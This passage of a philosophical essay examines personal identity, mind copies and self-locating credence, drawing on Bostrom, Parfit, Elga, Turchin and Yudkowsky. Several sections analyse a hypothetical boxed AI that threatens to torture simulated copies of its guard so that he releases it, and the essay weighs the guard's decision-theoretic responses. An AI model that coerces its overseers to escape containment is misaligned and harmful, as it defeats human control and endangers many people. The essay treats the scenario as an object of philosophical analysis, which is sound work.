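| Mind uploading | 27.46% | 54.23% | 18.80% | 1,016 |

The percentages include philosophers who only lean towards an answer, and some chose more than one.

On personal identity in general, 43.65 percent of respondents favoured a psychological view, 19.07 percent a biological view, and 14.86 percent a further-fact view, on which survival depends on something beyond continuity of mind or body, such as having the same soul. So most of those who think that uploading means death probably have some reason other than the belief that we are organisms. Some may doubt that the emulation would feel anything, since only 39.19 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious. Others may think that copying is the wrong sort of cause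 for the mental continuity that survival requires.

The survey did not cover cases like Ruth's, in which the original lives on after the copying. Fewer philosophers would probably call her copy the same person. A follower of Nozick, for example, could choose "survival" for uploading and still deny that the copy is Ruth while the original is alive.

### One headache or two?

Ruth had a headache when she lay down. Suppose the simulated room matches the real one so well that for a minute after noon, she and the copy have exactly the same experience, including the stain they see on the ceiling and the throbbing they feel. How many headaches there are is a separate question from how many people there are. Bostrom (2006) points out in *Quantity of experience* that one person might have two identical experiences at once, and two people might share a single experience.

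Bostrom calls the view that there are two experiences Duplication and the view that there is only one Unification. He thinks the choice between them is more than a matter of words because it affects what we should do and what we can know.

If Unification is true, the technicians add no pain to the world during that minute by running the copy, because the headache already exists. Bostrom finds it implausible that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist elsewhere. Cosmologists think the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance alone will produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. Under Unification, every possible pain then exists whatever we do, so nobody can cause a new one.

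Unification, the view that each possible experience exists only once however many brains have it, also makes it hard to learn from observation in an infinite universe. Physicists have measured the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 kelvin. Even if that is correct, some observers in an infinite universe will get a reading of 3.1 by a freak error. We can normally still trust our reading, because far more observers get the correct one. But if unification is true, experiences of reading 3.1 are just as common as experiences of reading 2.7, so our reading isn't evidence of the true temperature.

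Bostrom adds that if Unification is true, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop two minutes later. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because a defender of Unification can say that your brain takes part in an experience all along and that other brains sometimes share it.

On an internet mailing list in 2008, a contributor who signed himself Bruno called Bostrom's argument about ethics "wishful thinking". He argued that ethics survives even if all experiences occur, because some are relatively common and others relatively rare. The charge of wishful thinking is partly fair, since a view can be true even if it would make our efforts pointless. But if running the copy makes a headache more common in a sense that matters morally, the technicians have increased something by starting the computer, which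 is close to what Bostrom means by Duplication.

Unification is most attractive if one thinks of a mind as an abstract pattern, as Alexander did when he suggested that consciousness might be a mathematical object. Writing the number seven twice does not create a second number. But a headache starts and ends at particular times, which makes it more like a performance than a number. Two orchestras playing the same symphony give two performances, which suggests that two copies of a person with the same headache have two headaches.

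Bostrom could find only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification in print. Zuboff defended it as part of his argument for a much more radical conclusion, that all conscious life belongs to a single person. On his view, an experience is mine because of a quality that every experience has, so every experience is mine.

Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with identical signals going into both. Surgeons exchange a small piece of one for the matching piece of the other, and repeat this until the brains have swapped all their matter. If you are the brain on the left, no single exchange seems enough to move you to the right, but at the end all your original matter is there. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends from the start.

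Bostrom replies that there could be two streams of experience throughout, one at each end of the table. Whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter, there are two experiences. This reply seems right. Zuboff's story does raise a puzzle about which brain is yours at the end, but someone could solve it by saying that you stayed on the left and got new matter, as living bodies do all the time.

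### A fraction of a mind

If there are two headaches, there must be a point at which the second one begins. To find it, Bostrom imagines a computer built from copper wires that runs a mind and its surroundings. He divides it in four steps:

1. Signals pass along each wire as usual.
2. Someone imagines a flat plane running down the middle of each wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
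4. Someone pulls the two halves apart, so that there are two computers running the same program.

The second mind must appear when the insulation is added, because imagining a plane changes nothing and the two halves already work independently before they are pulled apart. This is surprising, because no current was crossing the plane. But before the insulation was added, current would have crossed into the lower half of a wire if something had blocked the upper half. Afterwards, each half could respond to different inputs. So the number of minds seems to depend partly on what would have happened in circumstances that never arose.

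The insulation can also be added one component at a time. If the two halves of each component rejoin before the next, the computer performs each tiny step twice, but these steps are too simple to produce any experience. If longer stretches of circuitry run separately for long enough, part of the experience occurs twice. For example, a headache might occur twice while the view of the ceiling occurs only once.

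Someone could instead make the insulation thicker everywhere at once. Bostrom treats leaky insulation as a device that lets each signal across with a certain probability. If no signal crosses during a run, the halves behave like two computers, but only by chance. He thinks a machine has to be reliable to some degree before it counts as running a program at all, and reliability comes in degrees, so the whole experience might occur a fractional number of times, such as 1.78.

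A single computer raises the same problem. Suppose that each of its parts gives the right output 99 times out of 100, and that by luck it runs a whole program without an error. Bostrom imagines a series of such lucky runs on less and less reliable machines, until the outputs are purely random. He sees no point in the series where the mind could suddenly disappear, though the purely random machine has none. He suggests that the amount of experience shrinks gradually, so that a machine could produce 0.85 of a mind. A pain in the amount of 0.3 would hurt exactly as much as any other. There would be less of it only in the way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

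One could also say that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable machine runs the program. Bostrom allows this, but thinks that fractions would describe the same facts more precisely. Fractional amounts of experience would also weaken Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. If the *amount* of the patient's experience fell to zero while its character stayed the same, the smell of his coffee would not fade, so he would have no fading to notice. And if a guard such as Dave should count minds by amount, a million copies at 0.3 each would make the odds that he is a copy 300,000 to 1, instead of the million to 1 he had expected.

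### "I will never have a bloody lip"

Many people find a simpler objection more convincing than any of these theories. One commenter on Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay wrote that if someone punched a billion copies of him in the face a billion times, "I will never have a bloody lip". Another made the same point about torture, and contrasted the copies with his future self, whose life he will live.

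A third reader argued that caring about simulated copies is about as justified as caring about one's future self, who is also only an approximate copy of one's present self. On Parfit's view, this argument has some force for Ruth before noon, because both women's states of mind will depend on hers. It is much weaker at half past twelve, because nothing that then happens in the simulation affects the woman in the canteen, and she will never feel the copy's toothache. Only someone who believes, as Zuboff does, that all experience belongs to one person has to disagree.

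The objection is a good reason to deny that the copy is the original, but it reassures the speaker only if he knows whether he is the original or a copy. Suppose that the original and a billion copies all write the comment. Each is right that punching the others won't hurt him. But if someone then punches all the copies, a billion of the people who wrote the comment will be hurt.

The argument also requires that the speaker is not one of the copies, which a theory of personal identity cannot establish. On almost any view, Dr. Evil's duplicate is not Dr. Evil, but the man who reads the letter still has to wonder which of the two he is. His doubt depends on there being two people, because if they were the same person, he could not be wrong about which one he was.

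Sometimes the premise is easy to establish. Ruth can be sure who she is before noon, when there is no copy yet. She can also be sure once she tastes her soup, if she knows that the simulation contains only a scanning room. If it also contains a canteen with the same soup, she can't be sure after tasting it. Adopting the biological view won't help her. She could reason that she is an animal, that no animals live in computers, and that she is therefore not in one, but the copy can reason in the same way, and her first step will be false. Olson himself imagines a machine that perfectly duplicates anyone who steps into it, and thinks that neither of the two people who wake up afterwards could find out which of them had stepped in.

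## Can a person be moved into a simulation by altering copies step by step?

If Ruth and her copy are two people, it is hard to see how running the copy could take Ruth anywhere. Alexander did not set out his argument for capture in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A consciousness is a pattern of information, whatever material carries it.
2. If a brain and a simulation run exactly the same pattern, they share a single stream of consciousness.
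3. The stream spreads over its runs in proportion to their number. With one brain and a million matching simulations, each holds one part in 1,000,001.
4. When the AI alters the simulations, the stream divides, and each branch keeps the share that its runs held before.

So 1,000,000/1,000,001 of the listener, or about 99.9999 percent, ends up in the simulation. The AI could also add the matching copies gradually. One copy would hold half of him, nine would hold 90 percent, and 99 would hold 99 percent.

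The AI never touches the listener's brain in any of this. Everything it does happens inside the computer, but the conclusion is about him.

### Does a pattern come in shares?

Alexander accepts the first premise because his atoms have changed over the years and he is still the same person. That is compatible with Bostrom's view that a brain and its copy have two streams of experience. Even if they have only one stream, it doesn't follow that each has a share of it.

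A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that two people can have the same web page open on their screens. Each has the whole page, and if one closes the window, the other doesn't get any more of it. If consciousness is like this, the listener's whole stream still occurs in his brain however many simulations the AI adds.

The second and third premises are also hard to reconcile. If running a pattern a second time adds no experience, it is odd that a million runs in the computer should outweigh the one in the brain. If each run does add experience, the natural conclusion is that there are 1,000,001 separate experiences, one in the brain and the rest in the computer, so there is no single stream that could be mostly in the computer.

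Someone could reply that one thing can have parts in many places. If a company with a single employee in London hires a million people in Lisbon, it is still one company, and almost all of it is now in Lisbon. So the two premises can both be true of the same thing. But a company consists of its staff, and nobody has explained what a stream of consciousness consists of, or why we should locate it by counting runs. The employee in London also hasn't moved, and he seems a better analogy for the listener than the company does.

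It is also unclear what counts as one run. Another reader imagined a simulator that could be sliced like a loaf of bread, with each slice still running the same mind. If shares depend on the number of runs, slicing the simulator would move a larger share of the listener into the computer without altering the simulation. Bostrom's example of the insulated wires gives one way to count runs, but there are others. Turchin, whose own proposal in *Back to the Future* needs something like shares, allows that a mind might count for more if it uses more energy, since one could divide it into several that use less. In that case, a million very efficient simulations might hold a smaller share of the listener than his brain does.

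### A replica on the Moon

Another reader objected that the argument gives consciousness strange powers. Suppose Dave is on Earth, and someone builds an atom-for-atom replica of him on the Moon, in a room just like his. If his consciousness spreads evenly over both, the Dave on Earth immediately becomes half as conscious, although nothing has happened to him physically.

The reader added that this might allow messages to travel faster than light. A friend near Alpha Centauri, more than four light years away, could repeatedly create and destroy replicas of a volunteer on Earth. An experimenter who watched the volunteer's consciousness fall and rise could read off a message at once. Alexander replied that the friend couldn't make an exact copy without knowing what the volunteer was experiencing, and that this information can't travel faster than light. The reader's answer was that the experimenter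 and the friend could agree on a design in advance and each build a person from it.

A better reply is that the share of a person's stream in one place doesn't determine how intense the experience feels. If half of Dave's stream is on the Moon, his headache can hurt just as much, and his room can look just as bright. Bostrom similarly distinguishes how much experience there is from how strong it feels. The volunteer would feel and behave the same whatever happened near Alpha Centauri, so the experimenter would have no difference to measure.

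This reply deals with the messages, but it also makes capture much less alarming. If Dave can lose half of himself to the Moon without any change in what he feels or does, he can lose 99.9999 percent of himself to the AI in the same way. The remaining millionth would feel and act just as the whole of him would have, so it is hard to say what he has lost.

Shares are even harder to make sense of if the universe is infinite and already contains endless exact matches of Dave's brain, because the AI's million simulations would not add a noticeable fraction to them. Turchin considers the related question of why anyone would need to make more copies if every possible copy already exists. He answers that the existing copies of the right kind have very little "measure", his word for the weight of a copy. But to compare infinite groups, he needs a way to assign weights that doesn't rely only on counting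 copies.

### When the copies see something different

Suppose Dave and his million copies sit in rooms with white walls. The AI tells them, truthfully, that at noon it will turn the simulated walls green. At noon, a million people see green walls and know they are copies, while one man still sees white walls and knows he is the original.

All of him is in the white room, outside the computer, including his body, his memories and everything he is now experiencing. Changing the copies does not change him, just as changing a word in a million photocopies of a letter does not change the letter.

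A defender of the argument could say that this man is only a small remnant of the person who existed before noon, most of whom is now looking at green walls. That reply would need an account of how a person continues from one moment to the next, and Alexander suggested one when he answered the reader's objection. On his account, a person's next stage is whatever pattern results after the present pattern has some contact with the world. If the present pattern has contact with the world in two places, two patterns could each count as the next stage.

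This is a reasonable description of fission, but it doesn't cover shares. Both patterns have an equal claim, and the man in the white room has lost nothing to the others. The million people who see identical green walls still match one another, so by the second premise they form only one stream. After noon there are two streams, one white and one green, and "half" is as good a description of the green stream's share as "99.9999 percent". If the AI gave every simulated room its own shade of green, there would be 1,000,001 streams.

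### Dividing only the credence

Before noon, it is still reasonable for each listener to have a credence of 99.9999 percent that he is a copy. At noon, each learns who he is from the colour of the walls. Learning this doesn't move anyone. A passenger who wakes on a night train and sees a Belgian station sign likewise learns where he is without being moved by the sign.

On this reading, the threat still works, because a listener can fear that he is one of the copies without any theory about streams. But the two readings differ on whether the AI should alter the copies. The threat works only while the copies match the original. If the simulated walls turned green a minute before the deadline, the original, who is the only one able to open the box, would see that his own walls hadn't changed and know that he was safe. So an AI that wants to get out should leave the copies alone until he has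 decided. On Alexander's reading, however, the AI captures the listener by making the copies different, so it could no longer threaten the original once the capture was complete.

### Copies that drift away

The AI could make the change too slowly for anyone to notice, for example by turning the simulated walls from white to green in a thousand steps, each too small to see. This raises the question of when the stream divides.

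Weatherson uses a similar series of colours against Elga's principle. In his example, Dr. Evil has made 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and put each of the thousand women in a coloured cell. Cell 0 is green, and the colours change gradually to blue at cell 250, red at cell 500 and yellow at cell 750, then back to green. Nobody can tell two neighbouring cells apart, so Elga's principle requires Dakota to think herself as likely to be in cell 1 as in cell 0, as likely to be in cell 2 as in cell 1, and so on. It follows that she must think herself as likely to be in cell 500, which is red, as in cell 0, although she can see that her walls are green.

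One situation can look like a second, and the second like a third, without the first looking like the third. Weatherson thinks Elga has two good ways to avoid this problem. He could follow the philosopher Delia Graff Fara, who denies that different colours can be impossible to tell apart. Or he could tighten his definition, so that two situations count as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. Cells 0 and 1 would then no longer count as similar, because some cell in the series looks the same as cell 1 but not as cell 0.

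Alexander's argument has a similar problem. If two runs share a stream whenever nobody inside could tell them apart, then each step shares a stream with the next, so the run with the white wall shares one with the run with the green wall, which is absurd. If runs must match exactly to share a stream, the stream divides at the first step, before anyone sees a difference. This second rule is consistent, but it makes capture very fragile, because any difference between a brain and its simulation, even in the timing of one neuron, would already have put them in separate streams.

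Credence can change gradually without any such dividing line. Suppose the color of the copies' walls has drifted so far from white that only one copy in a thousand still judges them white, while the original is sure to judge his own walls white. About 1,001 people then judge their walls to be white, so the odds that any one of them is a copy have fallen from a million to one to a thousand to one. Once the chance that a copy makes this mistake drops to one in a billion, the odds are a thousand to one that a man who judges his walls white is the original, even though the original has been in the same white room throughout.

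### Copies that become more accurate

The AI could also start with a poor copy and improve it. After an hour's conversation with Dave, it runs a simulated man who has Dave's opinions and sense of humour but an invented childhood. It then learns more and corrects the copy one memory at a time, until a man who was only rather like Dave matches him perfectly. One might think that at some point in between, the AI has captured most of Dave.

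Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a series of operations, the Combined Spectrum, that raises the same question. At the near end, surgeons leave him as he is. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and he wakes up with a few of Greta Garbo's apparent memories and a new liking for acting. Further along, they replace more cells, so less of his body and mind remains. At the far end, they destroy him completely and build a replica of Garbo as she was at 30.

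The person at the near end of the range is clearly Parfit, and the one at the far end clearly is not. If there must always be a definite answer, then in some pair of neighbouring cases a difference of a few cells determines whether he wakes up or dies. Nobody could ever discover which pair it is. Asking the patients would not help, because the first one to deny being Parfit might be wrong. Parfit found such a boundary very hard to believe. He concluded that in the middle of the range, "Will that person be me?" is an empty question, because someone who knows how much of the brain and mind will remain already knows everything there is to know.

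This may seem to support the idea that the AI has captured part of Dave, since the copy can be more or less like him. Parfit noticed that most people resist the idea of partial identity when pain is involved, because they think that someone who will be fully conscious of an agony "cannot be partly me". He thought they were wrong to insist on a yes or no in every case. But his examples, unlike Dave's case, leave no original behind. In the Combined Spectrum there is only one patient, and the question is what to call the person who wakes up.

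Dave still exists at every stage of the AI's work. The closest comparison in Parfit's book is the Branch-Line Case, in which a machine scans a man and builds a replica of him on Mars without destroying him. Parfit says that it then makes a real difference whether the man on Earth or the replica will feel a pain. If the AI corrects the copy's memory of a bicycle, the copy becomes more like Dave, but Dave loses none of his own mind. Giving the copy 90 percent of his memories likewise only makes it more similar to him.

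An AI with access to Dave's brain would have a better chance of moving him. In what Parfit calls the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace 1 percent of a person's brain and body with exact duplicates of the old cells, or 50 percent, or 99 percent. He thinks most people would find survival in every case the least implausible answer. If the new parts were in a computer, the patient might end up there. But this would require operating on the original Dave, which Alexander's AI never does.

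### What to expect before the copying

A person might also ask what to expect before the copies are made. Suppose that at noon technicians will make 99 simulated copies of Ruth, and that she and the copies will all wake with their eyes closed. At 12:01, each should think it 99 percent likely that she is a copy. But it may not follow that at 11:59 Ruth should be 99 percent sure that she will wake up in a simulation.

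Turchin reasons this way, holding that uncertainty about one's location applies to future copies as well as existing ones, though he says this depends on assumptions about personal identity. Elga's principle doesn't support the step, because there is only one Ruth at 11:59.

If she is still uncertain about her future, it is unclear what she is uncertain about. If she is a living animal, she will certainly wake up in the scanner. If all hundred women continue her equally well and nothing else matters, she already knows that one will go to lunch and 99 will not, so she has nothing left to guess. She would face a lottery if she had a soul that went to one of the hundred at random, but nobody in this debate relies on that. The 99 percent may therefore be the right answer only after noon, because before then she may have nothing to be uncertain about.

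Repeated copying makes the difference clearer. Suppose a machine copies only the original, once a second. Someone who asks what to expect might give herself an even chance of still being the original after each step. In *The I-Less Eye* (2010), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, this reasoning gives a probability of 0.5^99 after 99 steps. But only a hundred people exist by then, and if none of them can tell who she is, each should give herself a one percent chance of being the original.

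| Copies made, one at a time | Following the original through each step | Counting everyone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 99 | about 1 in 6 × 10^29 | 1 in 100 |

The methods assign different weights to the copies. With ten copies, following the steps gives the earliest copy a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, while counting people at the end gives every copy 1/11. Miller and Turchin call the first kind of method path-dependent, because the order of copying matters, and the second state-dependent. They connect the choice between them to whether a person's identity depends on continuity, and find that both lead to strange results.

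If eleven people already exist and each wants to know whether she is the original, it seems right to count them and give each a one in eleven chance, since exactly one of them is. The much smaller figure matters only if a person moves along the branches and goes one way or the other by chance at each fork.

### The Anthropic Trilemma

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) describes how such expectations could seem to give someone psychic powers. In his scenario, you are a computer program and have bought a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. You arrange for your program to stop before the draw. If you lose, it resumes. If you win, the computer makes a trillion copies of you and wakes them all for ten seconds to see the words "You won!". It then stops them and merges them into one program, which carries on.

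The copies can be merged because they are identical. The computer compares two of them bit by bit, keeps each bit on which they agree, and deletes the whole program if it finds a difference.

If every copy counts equally, winning has a weight of one billionth times a trillion, or 1,000, and losing has a weight of almost 1. So you should expect to see "You won!" with a probability of about 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 percent. You will still have won after the copies merge, so you seem to have almost guaranteed yourself a fortune by using some computing time. Nobody else would notice anything odd, because to them your ticket has the usual chance of winning.

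Despite the name, Yudkowsky lists five possible responses:

- Accept that the trick works, and that people can steer their own future experience by making copies at the right moment.
- Expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Bostrom suggested this when Yudkowsky put the problem to him.
- Deny that you can meaningfully expect to be yourself in five seconds' time, and not, say, the singer Britney Spears. There will be several people in five seconds, and none of them is connected to you in a way that makes their experiences the ones you should expect.
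- Deny that a trillion copies have more weight than one.
- Look to quantum mechanics, where the weights behave differently. If you split into a trillion quantum branches, together they have the same weight as you had before, so splitting and merging gain you nothing.

Yudkowsky is not satisfied with any of them. Bostrom's response conflicts with an ordinary rule of probability. If you are 99.9 percent likely to have won after five seconds, and anyone who has won by then will still have won ten seconds later, you should be about 99.9 percent likely to have won after fifteen seconds. Bostrom's response implies instead that you should be almost certain you will have lost.

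Giving up expectations about your own future would make selfishness pointless. Yudkowsky doubts that, however selfish he was, he could jump off a cliff believing that somebody else would hit the ground. Denying extra weight to copies has the problems that Bostrom found with treating copies as sharing a single experience in a very large universe. It also may not stop the trick, because each copy could look at a slightly different picture and forget it before the copies merge. Quantum branching avoids the whole problem, but Yudkowsky doesn't see what similar rule could govern a computer, where the number of processors running a mind can go up or down.

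Alexander's argument relies on the same step as the lottery trick, that running more copies of a person in some situation makes that person more likely to end up in it. If a person should expect to be in a computer because it runs a million copies of them, they should also expect to win the lottery if a trillion copies of them are run as winners. Anyone who believes in capture should either expect to win or explain why the copies count in the first case but not the second. A conservation rule like the quantum one would also limit capture. If the AI scanned Dave once and then copied the file a million times, the million copies would have to divide the first copy's share.

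Bostrom's answer seems less strange if we take the figures to describe the people who exist at each time. After five seconds, winners have nearly all the weight, and after fifteen they have hardly any. The contradiction appears only when we follow a single person between the two times and ask what her chances are. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) avoids that question by considering what you would give up for your copies. In its example, you would not sacrifice a chocolate bar now so that one of the winning copies could have two. You would lose a whole bar, and if you value your copies' average welfare, two bars for one copy among a trillion would add almost nothing to it.

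In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Wei Dai wrote that he had tried for some time to make probabilities of future experience work and had given up. He thought they should play no part in the decisions of beings who can copy and merge themselves. But much of what people want depends on what they expect to experience. Dai asked whether someone due to be tortured in an hour should spend that hour making as many copies of themselves as possible who won't be tortured. Twelve years later, he was not aware of any significant progress.

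### An afterlife by copying

Alexander's scenario of a benevolent superintelligence implies that the answer to Dai's question is yes. The superintelligence could not contact the dying person directly, and she might even live in another universe, but Alexander supposed it could work out her state of mind by calculating how simple universes develop. It would then run perhaps a thousand copies of her, starting from the moment of her death.

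If the person has died, nobody remains outside the simulation to say that she is the original, so the objection about the white walls doesn't apply. Every theory of identity in the previous section except the biological one could allow a single copy to be her, but under a no-branching clause, none of a thousand equally good copies would be her. The number of copies matters to Alexander because he wants to draw the person away from her old body, but her death removes that reason.

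If she were copied a minute early, the copies would remember falling ill and then feel well, but the woman in the bed would still go through her last minute and die. Even copying her exactly on time wouldn't make that minute any easier, and at most would give her further experiences afterwards.

### Rescuing people from the past

Turchin wants to relieve past suffering, even from long ago, while it is being experienced. In one of his examples, a woman is dying in pain from cancer at midnight. One second later by her clock, though perhaps millions of years later in history, a benevolent AI starts a thousand copies of her. They remember the pain, but it has stopped, and they learn that they are cured. Turchin reasons that her next moment could be any of 1,001, one for the original and one for each copy, so she should expect relief with a probability of about 99.9 percent.

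The AI doesn't know who suffered or when. Turchin therefore proposes that it should generate minds at random until it has covered every possible sufferer, and that many such AIs in different universes should divide the work without communicating. He assumes that:

- What makes a later moment hers is that it includes the memory of the earlier one. No soul or physical connection is necessary.
- Her chance of finding herself in a particular kind of moment depends on how many copies of it there are.
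- She may reason as if her next moment were a random draw from all the candidates, which is his use of the self-sampling assumption.

In an earlier version of Turchin's proposal, the AI made copies of the suffering moment itself, so that the sufferer could not tell where she was. Colleagues objected that this would create much new suffering, and Turchin agreed. In his revised version, the copies begin a moment later, after the pain has stopped.

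However, the woman in the hospital is still in pain. In Turchin's own list of steps, the suffering continues in its original place, after which the AI makes another thousand copies of the next moment, and so on. After a minute there are 60,000 healthy women who remember being ill and one woman who has been in pain for a minute longer. The AI has lowered the proportion of these women who are in pain without shortening anyone's pain.

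Turchin could reply that this description assumes a single woman stays in the bed, which he denies. On his view, all 1,001 next moments follow equally from the one at midnight. But the painful one is among them, and it hurts just as much as if the AI had done nothing. So even on his assumptions, someone with as good a claim as any to be the woman at midnight goes on suffering.

By his reasoning, each further second she spends in pain after midnight is also strong evidence that nobody is running the copies meant to rescue her. If someone were running them, she would have had only one chance in 1,001 of still being in pain a second after midnight, whereas without them she would have been certain to be.

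Turchin recognises that his proposal assumes a lot. He compares it to winning Yudkowsky's lottery and says it needs the same "anthropic magic". Elsewhere he suggests that a sufferer who is unsure about the philosophy could still give the method a 10 to 50 percent chance of working, though he doesn't derive these figures. He also notes that a cruel AI could use the method to steal people back by running larger numbers of tormented copies, but he hopes that kind AIs will have far more computers.

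News of a rescue could comfort someone. If Ruth was going to be tortured, learned that a thousand copies of her would be spared, and then woke up unsure whether she was one of them, she would have good reason to feel relieved. If she was the original, her relief would last until the torture began. Turchin's past sufferers would not have even this temporary relief, unless they already believed in such a rescue.

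The copies would need some connection back to the original to affect what she experiences. Parfit imagined a man in an exam who can split his mind in two by raising an eyebrow. Each half works on a different calculation for ten minutes, unaware of the other. When he lowers the eyebrow, the halves reunite, and he remembers doing both calculations. What happened in each half affects the whole man because he now has its memories. Neither Alexander's superintelligence nor Turchin's sends anything back to the woman in the bed.

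## How should someone respond to threats or promises made through copies?

Even if a guard rejects the capture claim, he may be one of the copies, and he has to answer the message. His answer should depend on how likely he is to be a copy, what he cares about, and how he thinks his choice is connected to the others' choices.

### Dr. Evil's calculation

Dr. Evil has the simplest choice, because he cares only about himself. Let d be his credence that he is the duplicate, T how bad torture would be for him, and V how much he would value carrying out his plan. Refusing costs him T if he is the duplicate, and surrendering costs him V if he is really on the moon. So he should surrender if

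d × T > (1 − d) × V

By Elga's principle, d is one half. Dr. Evil should then surrender if he dreads torture more than he wants to destroy the Earth, which Elga assumes he does. If the Philosophy Defense Force had made a million duplicates, he should surrender even if T were only slightly more than a millionth of V, so the threat of a toothache might be enough.

### When other people bear the cost

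Dave's choice affects others too. Suppose, as in Alexander's version, that a million copies of him are already running, and the AI will torture each copy who refuses. If the original opens the box, the AI will escape and kill eight billion people. A copy who "opens the box" changes nothing outside the computer.

Even if Dave is 99.9999 percent sure that he is a copy, opening the box has a one in a million chance of causing eight billion deaths, which amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. If he would rather suffer the torture than let 8,000 strangers die, he should refuse. If he would let 100,000 strangers die to escape it, by this calculation he should open the box.

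### Choosing alone or choosing for everyone

The calculation leaves out the million other people in exactly Dave's state of mind who are making the same choice. He can expect them all to choose as he does. Ana's decision at the dam had this feature too.

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what each option would cause. Dave's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so he treats them as fixed, as in the calculation above. Under evidential decision theory, he compares what he should expect given that he takes each option. If he opens the box, he can be practically certain that the original opens it too. He can also choose a policy, by asking which single answer would be best for all 1,000,001 to give.

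The table applies these methods to a case in which Dave considers his own torture as bad as the deaths of 100,000 strangers. He cares what happens to the other copies only in the last row. Losses are measured in strangers' deaths.

| Method | Cost of refusing | Cost of opening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 100,000 | 8,000 | Open |
| Evidential | 100,000 | 8 billion | Refuse |
| Policy that Dave chooses before the copying, for his own sake and the outsiders' | 0 | 8 billion | Refuse |
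| Policy that counts every copy's torture equally | 100 billion | 8 billion | Open |

The first two rows describe people with the same desires and credences. If everyone follows causal theory, all 1,000,001 open the box and eight billion people die. Each person who opens it considers those deaths 80,000 times worse than his own torture, so each would have preferred everyone to refuse. A causal theorist can reply that each did the best he could, since he had no control over the others' choices. But if Dave could have bound himself to refuse before the AI copied him, he should have done so according to causal theory, because the copies would have inherited the commitment.

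A reader of Armstrong's scenario devised a variant in which evidential theory does worse. The AI will create the copies only if the original refuses, and it will torture them whatever they answer. A selfish Dave gains nothing by opening the box, because he is in no danger if he is the original and can't escape if he is a copy. But refusing would be evidence that the original refused, and therefore that Dave is probably one of a million copies, while opening the box would be evidence that no copies exist. Evidential theory therefore tells him to open it.

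In Armstrong's version, the copies also exist only if the original refuses, but the AI spares those who agree to open the box. Causal decision theory gives no stable answer in this case. If Dave expects to refuse, he should think he is probably a copy, which is a reason to open the box. But if he expects to open it, he must be the original, which is a reason to refuse. In a discussion of Bostrom's argument, Wei Dai argued that assigning a probability to being in a simulation makes no sense when one's own decision helps determine whether the simulations exist.

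### Decisions without self-locating credences

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right decisions in such cases without first asking how likely one is to be a copy. He uses only the probabilities of the possible worlds, what the agent wants, and the fact that identical agents make the same choices. His approach avoids what *Against Self-Location* calls "pure" self-locating credences, which concern one's position within a single possible world.

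His main example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she pays £x and wants the largest total gain across all her awakenings. Her expected gain is

½ × 2 × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

She should therefore buy at any price below two thirds of a pound, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, the factor of 2 drops out and her expected gain is ½ − x, so she should pay at most 50p, as a halfer would. She can work out either price without deciding how confident to be of tails.

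If Beauty is selfish, the most she should pay depends on what she counts as herself. Armstrong imagines a coin toss that creates two identical women, Beauty and Snow White, on tails and only one of them on heads. Beauty should pay up to two thirds of a pound if she doesn't care what happens in a world that contains only Snow White, and up to half a pound if she counts whichever woman exists on heads as herself.

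If Beauty averages over outsiders as well as her own awakenings, the amount she will pay rises from half a pound to nearly two thirds of a pound as she includes more outsiders. Dave's credence under SSA rose in the same way as his reference class grew. Armstrong takes this as a sign that choosing a reference class corresponds to choosing whom to care about.

He also observes that an evidential theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal theorist who uses SIA. Suppose Dave starts with a credence of 0.001 that the million copies exist and minds every copy's torture equally. Under SIA, he is 1,000 times as likely to be a copy as to be the original, so a causal theorist in his position would open the box if 1,000 tortures are worse than the AI's escape. Under SSA with the narrow reference class, the chance that the copies exist stays at 0.001, but an evidential theorist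 counts the torture of all million, so the expected number of tortures is again 1,000.

Other writers have tried to work out which credences are right by asking which ones lead to good decisions. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers problems in which the payoffs of separate awakenings add up. In such problems, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her expected total, but a halfer sometimes does not. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) presents a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against those who follow evidential decision theory. Armstrong objects that earlier betting arguments assume something about how much the agent at each awakening values her other awakenings.

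Copies who differ slightly can't assume that they will choose alike. Armstrong therefore introduces "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how two agents' choices are related that come true if both agents hold them. For example, if two agents in symmetrical positions both believe that they will choose alike, they will reason in the same way and do so. A shared belief that they will choose differently would be false, because they would still reason in the same way. Armstrong does not claim that everyone ought to reason with such linkings. Agents who differ may also need an agreed way to share the gains.

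Wei Dai recommended something similar in 2010, suggesting that a person should consider himself to be all of his copies at once and decide for all of them. A later reply in the same discussion called this advice technically correct but incomplete, and gave an example. At midnight, you will learn from one device whether you are in a simulation. A second device, if you switch it on now, will then give you pleasure if you are simulated and pain if you are not. The choice has no wider effects. To decide, you need to weigh the simulated copies' pleasure against the original's pain, and the advice doesn't include a way to do that. Someone who gives up self-locating probabilities therefore still needs weights that serve much the same purpose.

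### Refusing to give in

A guard's policy may also affect whether anyone threatens him. When Armstrong published his scenario, Yudkowsky commented that he always presses the reset button in such situations and so would never find himself in one. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know it had nothing to gain by making or carrying out the threat.

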